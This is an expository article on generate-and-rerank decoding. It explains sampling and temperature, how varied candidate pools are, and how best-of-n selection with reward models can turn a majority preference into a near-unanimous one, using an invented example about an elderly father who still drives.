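# Generate-and-rerank decoding: varied candidate answers and selection by values

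## Background: drawing several answers and choosing one

In generate-and-rerank decoding, a language model, called the generator, writes several answers to the same prompt, and the user sees one of them. Each answer is a candidate, and the candidates for one prompt form the pool. A second program, the scorer, gives each candidate a number, and a fixed rule picks one based on those numbers. In the usual version, only the generation step is random.

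Drawing several answers suits arithmetic problems because the wrong ones do no harm if the pool contains a correct answer and the scorer can recognise it. Questions that depend on values have no answer key, and people who have thought hard about them still disagree. A system's builder may therefore want its answers to these questions to differ from one another but all be acceptable. It is not clear in advance that random drawing followed by fixed selection can achieve both.

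### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write as

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

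A program produces text by picking one token, appending it and running the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always yields the same text. That text may not be the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "Take" with probability 0.6 or "Book" with probability 0.4, and the likeliest continuation has probability 0.5 after "Take" and 0.9 after "Book". Greedy decoding starts with "Take" and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although an answer starting with "Book" has probability 0.36.

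Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared sampling with greedy decoding. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% with sampling. On AlpacaEval 2, which consists largely of simpler open-ended requests, sampling scored slightly higher, at 29.2 against 26.8. A single random sample is likely to be wrong where few answers are right, but drawing many samples can produce a right one. Song and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Llama-2-7B, an older model, reached 97.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the experimenters took the best of 256 random attempts. That figure depends on having some way to tell which attempt is best.

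### Draw, score, select

The design has three steps. The generator draws n candidates independently for one prompt, the scorer gives each of them a number, and the selection rule uses the numbers to settle what the user receives. The commonest rule is best-of-n, which returns the candidate with the highest score. In the notation of Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, with x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the candidates and r for the score, it returns y_k* where

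k* = argmax r(x, yₖ), over k = 1, …, n

With n = 1, this is plain sampling. A filter instead removes every candidate that scores below a threshold and does not rank the rest.

The following example is invented, and later calculations reuse it. The prompt is "My elderly father still drives. What should I do?" A real generator would word its replies in thousands of ways, but in this example they fall into four kinds.

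| Kind of answer | Probability | Score | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the keys | 0.50 | 0.8 | yes |
| B: arrange a medical driving test | 0.30 | 0.9 | yes |
| C: leave it to him | 0.15 | 0.7 | yes |
| D: get his licence withdrawn with a false report | 0.05 | 0.1 | no |

These numbers are invented, not taken from a real model. The last column is also assumed, but it has a rationale. A puts the safety of other road users first, while C puts the father's right to run his own life first, and sensible families disagree about which to choose. B refers the question to a doctor or an examiner, and D requires the user to lie to an authority.

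If n is 4 and the generator draws A, C, A and D, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, best-of-4 returns one of the two As. B has the highest score of all, but selection can only return answers the generator has drawn. A second run on the same prompt might well include a B, and the user would then get the answer about the driving test. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove D and leave A, C and A, and the system would still have to choose among them, perhaps at random.

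### Scores learned from comparisons

The scorer can be a classifier that checks a rule, or another language model that judges the answers. The most studied kind is the reward model, which learns from human comparisons. Developers collect comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. For the reward model they took a language model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula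 from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. If the invented scores are read on this scale, B leads D by 0.8, and the formula predicts that labellers choose B over D 69% of the time. For each comparison in the data, the training loss is −ln sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser), which is 0.37 if the labeller chose B and 1.17 if the labeller chose D. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The labellers' choices are noisy. Even though Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, labellers and researchers agreed on only 77% of a sample of comparisons (researchers agreed with one another on 73%).

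The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four scores in the example would leave every predicted preference unchanged. Best-of-n would return the same answers, but the filter at 0.5 would let D through with a score of 5.1. Somebody therefore has to choose the zero point, and Stiennon and colleagues did so by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so shifting the scores for each prompt by a different amount would fit the data equally well. A score of 0.7 on a question about driving may not mean the same as 0.7 on a question about inheritance.

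Best-of-n ignores the size of the difference between scores, so a score of 0.9 beats 0.8 just as it beats 0.1. This discards useful information. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, includes 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right ones. The invented scorer would pass, because its scores for A, B and C lie within 0.2 of one another and the lowest of them is 0.6 above D.

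### Where the method came from and who uses it

Papers on best-of-n usually trace it to two OpenAI projects. One is the summarisation work just described, although Stiennon and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which retrains the generator to get higher scores. The other is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which taught GPT-3 to search the web with Bing, collect quotations and write answers with references, mostly to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano and colleagues then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and kept the one their reward model ranked highest.

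People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time, a win rate that usually counts ties as half. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the win rate was 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection did better because the model could visit many more websites and judge what it had found with hindsight. Against answers that people had written with the same browsing tool, the best-of-64 system's win rate was 56%. Labellers were looking for factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, so these figures are good evidence that selection works when the standard is shared, but rather weak evidence about questions where the standard itself is disputed. The chat systems LaMDA and Sparrow applied the idea to conversation in 2022.

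Five years after WebGPT, the method is still widely used (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*), in good part because it needs only samples from the generator. Training methods such as *ORPO* (2024) change the model's weights, which customers of a commercial model cannot change. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's in-car assistant to its drivers' feedback. They also warn that a larger n can amplify the scorer's errors, a problem known as over-optimisation.

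Anthropic described a two-stage version in its September 2025 release notes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its "high compute" result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The result rose from 77.2% to 82.0%, but Anthropic did not report how much the filter and the scorer each contributed. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) has the generator verify its own candidates instead of using a separate scorer. A thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *How to run multiple agents in parallel?*, mentions a command named best-of-n that gives one task to several different models and compares the outcomes. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a more loosely related method, in which the system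 may revise or combine parallel ideas before it answers. Developers also use the method in training, by fine-tuning a model on the selected answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this rejection sampling and treats it as one of the core stages. Unlike the question about the father, the coding cases have tests that a bad answer fails.

### Measuring spread and movement

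To compare selection rules one needs numbers for how varied the returned answers are and how far they have moved from what the generator would have given unaided. Entropy measures the first:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The sum runs over the kinds of answer. For the four kinds in the example, the entropy is 1.14 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The exponential of the entropy, called the effective number of answers, is easier to interpret. Here it is about 3.1, which means the generator's output is as spread out as if 3.1 kinds were equally common. It would be 4 if all four kinds were equally common, and 1 if the system always returned the same kind.

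KL divergence measures the movement. Write p for the generator's distribution and q for the distribution of the answers that users receive:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the system returns answers that the generator seldom gives. Beirami and colleagues explain why developers like to keep it small: a system that stays near the generator largely preserves the generator's abilities. A system that returned A every time would have a KL divergence of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats. For one that returned B every time the figure is ln(1/0.3) = 1.20. Their effective number of answers is 1 in both cases, so the two measures pick up different things. (Within each kind selection may also favour some wordings over others, so a figure computed over four kinds is a lower bound on the divergence between full texts.)

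### Kinds of variety, kinds of predictability

"Varied" can refer to how much the n candidates for a single prompt differ, how much the returned answer changes when the same prompt is run again, or how much answers differ across prompts and users. In the third sense, a woman whose father has had two accidents might get different advice from a man whose father drives to the shop once a week. With plain sampling, the first two senses amount to the same thing, since each run is one draw. With selection, they can differ. If every pool contains A, B, C and D, and B always scores highest, best-of-n returns B every time and the user never sees the variety in the pool.

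Variety across prompts can also change independently of variety within a single prompt. *ORPO*, which introduces a preference-training method, compared its models with models trained by a rival method, DPO, measuring the similarity of eight answers to one prompt and of answers to different prompts. ORPO gave the least varied answers to a single prompt, but with one of the two base models, Phi-2, its answers to different prompts were more varied than DPO's. Studies of "diversity" are therefore hard to compare unless one knows which kind they measured. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts them by this distinction and by whether the variety is in wording or meaning. The question about the father calls for variety in meaning, since ten phrasings of "take the keys" are all the same answer.

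Predictability divides too. It can mean that the same answer comes back every time, or that whatever comes back lies within bounds. Run-to-run agreement, the probability that two independent runs return the same kind of answer, captures the first sense; it is the sum of the squared probabilities. The probability of an acceptable answer captures the second. Some imaginary systems for the example show how far apart the two can lie:

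| What the system returns | Effective number | KL (nats) | Run-to-run agreement | Probability acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain sample | 3.1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Always D | 1 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B or C, equally often | 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |

The system that always recommends the false report is perfectly predictable in the first sense. The system in the last row is less repeatable than plain sampling, but it stays close to the generator in KL divergence and never returns an unacceptable answer.

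## Sampling the candidates, and how much variety they hold

Even a good scorer can only choose from the answers in the candidate pool. Developers can make the pool more varied by changing the token probabilities, using a search method that favors differences between candidates, or changing the prompt. All of these can raise some measure of diversity, but it is less clear how often they add answers that differ in substance. Researchers also disagree about how narrow the pools are without these methods.

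### Temperature and cutoffs

At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly it spreads them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

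| Temperature | Probabilities | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.51 / 0.31 / 0.19 | 2.8 |

(Two of the rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The odds of one token against another are exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. A gap of 1 therefore gives odds of 7.4 to 1 at T = 0.5, 2.7 to 1 at T = 1 and 1.6 to 1 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. As T grows, the probabilities of the three tokens approach a third each, but their order stays the same.

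A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more, and at most points in a sentence the great majority would be nonsense. A higher temperature makes each of these only slightly more probable, but there are so many that the chance of sampling one rises noticeably. Developers therefore often combine temperature with a cutoff, which drops the least probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

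Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 and T = 1, the example becomes 0.73 / 0.27. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps two tokens at T = 1, because their probabilities add up to 0.91, but all three at T = 2. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.067 at T = 1, which keeps the third token, and 0.087 at T = 0.5, which removes it. This setting keeps every token whose logit is within 2.3 × T of the highest, so raising the temperature also loosens the cutoff.

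In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption behind each rule. Top-k works well if the number of sensible next tokens is roughly constant, top-p if the sensible tokens hold a stable share of the probability, and min-p if the least likely sensible token has a stable fraction of the most likely token's probability. No fixed k suits both "The capital of France is", which has one sensible next token, and "My favourite animal is the", which has hundreds.

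On many commercial models, these settings have less effect than their names suggest. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers, and then repeated the test at temperature 0. The answers varied as much as before on 47 of the 105 routes, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Setting the temperature on such a route may therefore have no effect.

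### Beams, prompts and lists

Beam search builds several answers at once. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps the few most probable, which often end up nearly identical. Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups and lowers the score of any token that an earlier group has already used at the same step. This makes the groups differ without any randomness, so the same prompt always gives the same candidates, and a fixed scorer always selects the same one. The candidates also depend on one another, whereas best-of-n assumes independent draws.

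Varying the prompt changes the generator's distribution itself. For the question about the father who still drives, a second prompt might add "Give weight to his independence". In this invented example, the addition lowers the probability of taking the keys (A) from 0.50 to 0.20 and raises that of leaving it to him (C) from 0.15 to 0.45. A pool drawn half from each prompt then has an effective number of 3.5 answers instead of 3.1, and the false report is no more common than before. A real prompt could just as well steer the generator towards something worse. Adding to the prompt also changes the question, so somebody has to decide which additions are fair.

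A third option is to ask for several answers in one reply, with a prompt such as "Suggest five different things I could do." The model writes each suggestion with the earlier ones in its context, so repeats are less likely than with independent samples. The system has to split the list before scoring the items, and the later items may be weaker because the earlier ones have used the obvious ideas.

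### Many wordings, few answers

Temperature and cutoffs act on tokens, and many of the branching points in a reply concern only its wording. "Take the keys" and "It may be time to remove his access to the car" share hardly a word and give the same advice. Entropy makes the point exact, because the entropy of the full text splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(kind) + H(text | kind)

The last term is the average entropy of the wording once the kind of answer is fixed. For the father, the entropy over the four kinds is 1.14 nats. If each kind also has 1,000 equally likely wordings, that adds ln 1000 = 6.91 nats. The effective number of texts is then about 3,100, but the effective number of kinds is still only 3.1. A million wordings per kind would raise the effective number of texts another thousandfold without changing the number of kinds.

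The scorer's range of choice depends on how many kinds the pool contains. A kind with probability p appears at least once among n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this probability over the four kinds gives an average of 2.4 kinds in a pool of 4 and 3.5 in a pool of 16. If a single kind had probability 0.9, however, all the candidates in a pool of 4 would be of that kind 66% of the time, and the scorer would be choosing only between phrasings.

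Raising the temperature seems the obvious remedy. In their study of 14 models, released in May 2026, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace its failure to the model's own probabilities, which they describe as badly calibrated. They define validity as the total probability of valid answers. Diversity is the effective number of answers among the valid ones, divided by how many valid answers exist, so it equals 1 when all of them are equally common. The table applies both definitions to the father's case, counting A, B and C as valid and treating each kind of answer as if it were one token:

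| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

At T = 2, probability is spread almost evenly among the acceptable answers, but the probability of the false report (D) has more than doubled. Keeping only the three most probable kinds would remove D at any temperature, but only because D is the least probable kind. If the generator gave D a probability of 0.15 and C 0.05, any cutoff that removed D would also remove C.

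Banayeeanzade and colleagues distinguish two faults in how a model assigns probability to tokens. Order calibration fails when valid tokens do not reliably rank above invalid ones, so no cutoff can separate them. Shape calibration fails when a few valid tokens hold most of the probability and the other valid tokens are mixed with invalid ones in a long tail.

To test the ordering, they took a prompt and a partial answer, tried possible next tokens one at a time, let the model complete each version greedily, and had another language model judge whether the result was valid. In one story-writing case with Qwen3.5-35B, they moved the cutoff down to the 80,000th token. Precision, the share of retained tokens that were valid, dropped sharply near the top of the list, while recall, the share of valid continuations retained, was still rising slowly much further down. Valid continuations were scattered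 among invalid ones, and larger models did only slightly better.

Small losses multiply as the answer gets longer. A cutoff that discards a fifth of the valid continuations at each of ten steps leaves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the valid answers reachable. A theorem in the study generalises this. If m steps force such a trade-off and the finished text must be valid with probability at least 1 − δ, the reachable share is at most (1 − δ)^(−C) × e^(−cm), for some positive constants c and C. In a companion result for shape, probabilities that fall off geometrically cap diversity at about 2^(−m) when validity is close to perfect, even if all the valid tokens rank at the top. Here m counts the steps with more than one valid token.

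Two tasks with known answer lists show the faults separately. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, it ranked the valid tokens first. A cutoff set using only the number of valid tokens at each step could therefore reach full validity and full diversity together, while ordinary cutoffs fell short because they cut in the wrong place. For strings of random digits, even a cutoff set this way did not immediately reach high diversity.

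The evidence is strongest for such tasks, where nobody disputes which answers are valid. For stories, validity depends on a judge model's ratings of grammar and sense, and for the father's case it would depend on a moral judgement that the framework takes as given. Still, the diagnosis suggests a reason to put a scorer after the generator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend that future decoders use some outside signal of validity, which a scorer that reads whole answers can provide. At T = 2, if the scorer recognised D as unacceptable and removed it from the pool, A, B and C would have shares of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24. That distribution is more even than plain sampling at T = 1 and contains no unacceptable answers.

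### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements of how similar a generator's samples are to each other. Jiang and colleagues gathered 26,070 open-ended queries that people had put to GPT-4 and chose 100 for testing. They sampled 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models, at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

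For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-query pairs. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models also resembled one another, with average similarities of 71% to 82%. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced identical lines. Drawing candidates from several models may therefore add less variety to a pool than a developer hopes.

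Jiang and colleagues then tried min-p at 0.1 with the temperature raised to 2. Extreme repetition became less common, but 81% of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. They concluded that more general remedies have to come from training. (The dataset also includes human ratings, which they used to show that reward models track people less well where people disagree.)

Most of the queries were not about values. In the full collection, 58% asked for creative content, 4.1% asked for personal advice, 2.3% were labelled value-laden and 2.5% controversial, though a query could have several labels. The averages are therefore little direct evidence about dilemmas like the father's.

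Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a comparison with unrelated queries proves very little, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. A fairer comparison uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The original team shared answers from 43 open models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among them. When a language model labelled the ideas, 20% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, and when a clustering algorithm separated them, 32% did. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72.

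Some of the effect remains. The 61.2% in the min-p test is roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this gap is real. They also found an average similarity of 0.805 in their own pool of 15 models, mostly from the 2025–26 generation, so the similarity seems to persist in newer models. How much of it is specific to language models is unknown, because neither team has usable human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People may well give similar answers too, since the comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus.

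That comparison is also the original paper's main example. Jiang and colleagues describe the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" as two primary clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compares time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 shared answers and 80.5% of 750 answers from their own pool, while weaving appeared in 3.3% and 13.6%, respectively. Both teams accept that one metaphor dominates, but they disagree about the remainder, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe as a long tail of rare alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other topics, and time was the least varied of the twelve when they compared answers from the same model. Jiang and colleagues concede that describing the answers as river and weaver may oversimplify, that embeddings may miss some creative variation,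 and that they have not established the cause.

The dispute about the tail matters in practice because a developer can only bring out alternatives that the model already produces at least occasionally. In the test of the pool of 15 models, the prompt asked for one metaphor, but 132 of the 750 replies offered several. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with those replies included and 1.9 without them. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 occurred only in replies that offered several. Most of these replies came from five models, and the test wasn't designed to study lists, but it suggests that asking for several answers can bring out ideas that single samples rarely contain. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite earlier work reporting that verbalized sampling, a prompting method aimed at the same problem, raises measured diversity.

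Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning adds little variety. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to 30 prompts with answers to four paraphrases of each, and similarity fell only from 0.821 to 0.781. Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed what the prompt asked for. Their most effective version, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images who avoids clichés, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary.

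The labelled ideas changed less. The most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Rewording evidently made the most common idea less dominant, but it may not have produced many new ones. Neither team checked whether the reworded prompts gave worse metaphors.

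Schaeffer and colleagues point to an earlier reanalysis of the human evaluations run by min-p's inventors, which found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. If that is right, we can't infer anything about other methods from min-p's failure. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that min-p scored slightly higher than top-p on embedding diversity (0.29 against 0.25) after they tuned each method and required a validity of at least 0.8. But top-k scored 0.33, and the variation around each figure was larger than these gaps. There is not yet firm support for the claim that only training can help or for the claim that prompting is enough.

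### What the measures count

Much of this dispute depends on how one measures variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, offer a definition that covers most of the options. They use the expected similarity between two answers drawn independently for the same prompt. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is the collision probability, Σ p², which equals run-to-run agreement under plain sampling. For the father's four kinds it is 0.365. Its inverse, 2.7, is another effective number of answers, lower than the 3.1 from entropy because it gives more weight to the common kinds. With the cosine of embeddings as the similarity, the same formula gives the kind of average that Jiang and colleagues report.

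That average is hard to interpret. Suppose two answers with the same idea have a cosine of 0.85, an invented figure, and two with different ideas have 0.71, in line with the medians above. The generator in the father's case would then average 0.365 × 0.85 + 0.635 × 0.71 = 0.76, while one that always said "take the keys" would average 0.85. Complete agreement and complete disagreement are only 0.14 apart, and differences in length or layout can easily outweigh that gap. In Parikh's pilot study, the model ernie-4.5 was the clearest outlier in content on an embedding measure, but its answers turned out to differ mainly in verbosity and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, it was in the more conventional half of the models.

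Lexical measures count overlapping words. Self-BLEU, for example, scores how many short word sequences an answer shares with the others in its pool, and other measures divide the number of distinct sequences by the total number. These measures take little compute and detect verbatim repetition, but they can score two phrasings of "take the keys" as entirely different.

Labelled ideas are the closest fit for a question about values, but somebody has to choose the labels. A medical examination and a road test could count as one kind of answer or two, and the effective number changes with that choice. Language models can label thousands of answers, but they tend to favour text that resembles their own, and people cannot label millions of answers by hand. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody has yet validated any measure against human judgements at the scale of the current claims. A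 developer working on a single application could reasonably start by reading a hundred candidates and sorting them by hand.

### One-word answers and a human comparison

Parikh's census avoids most of these problems by asking for a single word. It gave each model 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each, mostly between July and early October 2026. Two answers count as the same only if the words match, after small corrections for plurals and spelling. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of the answers for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word took at least 80% of all answers. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

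These shares pool all the models, but a generate-and-rerank system usually draws its candidates from one. Single models also tend to give little variety. Claude Fable 5 averaged 1.6 different words in eight attempts and named gouda as its cheese all eight times. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, but v3.2, a later model built on the same base, did so in only 7. Parikh attributes the difference to training after the base model. Reasoning before answering also seems to narrow the choice. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

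Unlike the metaphor studies, the census includes a comparison with people. Psychologists have long asked people to list members of a category, and Parikh used the first item each person gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models, counting one vote per model, and 8.9 for the people. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 and were listing as many items as they could. The narrow sample is unlikely to explain the gap, since a broader population would probably have varied more.

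The one exception was naming a country, where 66% of the people chose their own, the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. People's answers vary partly because of their different lives, and a model given a prompt with no other context has no home country to name.

Models still had favourite answers when asked for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian. A prompt that asks for unconventional advice about an elderly driver might likewise keep producing the same advice.

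The least concentrated category was "virtue", where the leading answer, honesty, took only 23%. This doesn't show that models give varied moral advice, because naming a virtue doesn't commit anyone to a course of action. Surveys offer somewhat better evidence. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two samples from a model agree, divided by how often two human respondents agree, on questions from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. The median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four models, so those three were clearly less varied than the public. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than human programmers. Whether a generator is too narrow depends on the model and the questions. These four models were small, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuning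 on human answers brought their ratios close to 1 on all three surveys.

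## What the reward model rewards, and whose values it carries

The scorer determines which answer in the pool reaches the user. A fixed scorer applies the same standard to every candidate, which makes the system easier to test and trust, but the standard can still be bad. If a scorer ranked the false report (D) highest, best-of-n would recommend lying to an authority whenever the pool contained a D. The standard may also be reasonable but one that only some users share. It depends on whose comparisons the developers collected and, less obviously, on the language model they built the scorer from.

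### Repeatable scores and variable verdicts

A scalar reward model computes a single number from a prompt and an answer, with no random step, so the same text always gets the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A language model acting as judge writes its verdict as text, and if the developer samples that text, the verdict can change between runs. If a judge ranks B above A in 80% of runs, two independent runs agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the selection step is random too. Taking the majority of five verdicts raises the agreement to 0.89 but requires five times as many judge runs. Greedy decoding would remove most of the variation, but Parikh's census found many commercial routes on which setting the temperature to 0 made no difference.

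Judges also tend to give coarse scores. Malik and colleagues tried showing the judge four candidates and asking for the best, and also tried asking it to rate each candidate separately from 1 to 10. With separate ratings, judges often gave several candidates the same score. A working system then needs a rule for ties, and that rule affects variety. If a judge gave A, B and C an 8 and D a 2, and the system picked at random among the 8s, users would receive A, B and C in the same proportions as the generator produces them. Taking the first tied candidate would have the same effect, because the generator draws candidates in random order. A coarse judge can therefore preserve more variety than a precise reward model.

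A scalar reward model gives identical text the same score but may score a paraphrase differently. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity using 100 items of everyday cultural knowledge for each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish). They edited the answers in four ways. One edit changed the central cultural fact but kept the label naming the culture. The other three kept the substance; one removed the label, one changed the language, and one rephrased the sentence. A sound model's score should change a lot after the first edit and only a little after the others.

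Only three of the ten scorers, the best of five scalar models and the best two of five judges, gave scores that depended more on the content of the text than on its surface. For the judges, Zhang and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the answer, so the result reflects wording and not the randomness of sampled verdicts. If one of the other seven scorers ranked two phrasings of "take the keys", it might put one first because of style alone. That would do little harm when both answers are A, but the same sensitivity could also put a well-phrased A above a clumsy B.

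### From a majority to unanimity

Even a reward model that learned its labellers' preferences perfectly would leave a problem for the selection rule. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, M and N, and 60% of labellers prefer M while 40% prefer N. Write g for the score of M minus the score of N. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average training loss for this pair is

L(g) = −0.6 ln sigmoid(g) − 0.4 ln sigmoid(−g)

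Its derivative is sigmoid(g) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(g) = 0.6. That gives

g = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Up to this point nothing has gone wrong. The gap records the split, and anybody who puts 0.41 back into the formula recovers the 60%. Best-of-n uses only the sign of the gap, however, and returns M whenever both answers are in the pool. N reaches the user only if all n candidates are N. If the generator draws the two equally often, the results are:

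| Candidates drawn | Users who receive M | Users who receive N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

With four candidates, 6% of users see the answer that 40% of people prefer, and with eight, hardly anyone does. The size of the majority doesn't affect these percentages. A 51/49 split gives a reward gap of 0.04 and a 90/10 split gives a gap of 2.20, but both produce the same percentages.

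The father's case works the same way. B, the driving test, scores 0.2 higher than C, leaving the decision to the father. If we read the invented scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, the formula predicts that 55% of labellers prefer B and 45% prefer C. Even so, best-of-n never returns C from a pool that contains a B.

A gap of 0.41 also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. Every labeller might be torn and choose M 60% of the time, or 60% of them might always choose M and 40% always choose N because the two groups hold different principles. Both populations produce the same comparisons on average and therefore the same scores. Serving M to everyone would disappoint nobody very much in the first population, but in the second it would always go against the principles of the 40% who choose N.

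Small samples of annotators can also misrepresent what most people prefer. Jiang and colleagues note that preference datasets typically have few annotators per item, and give the example of one with three. If the population splits 60/40, most of a random group of three will favour the less popular answer 35% of the time. With 25 people, this still happens 15% of the time. A reward model learns from many prompts, so errors on single items may partly cancel out. But if few prompts in the data resemble the one about the father, a few annotators may in effect have decided what all later users are told.

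### Scores where people disagree

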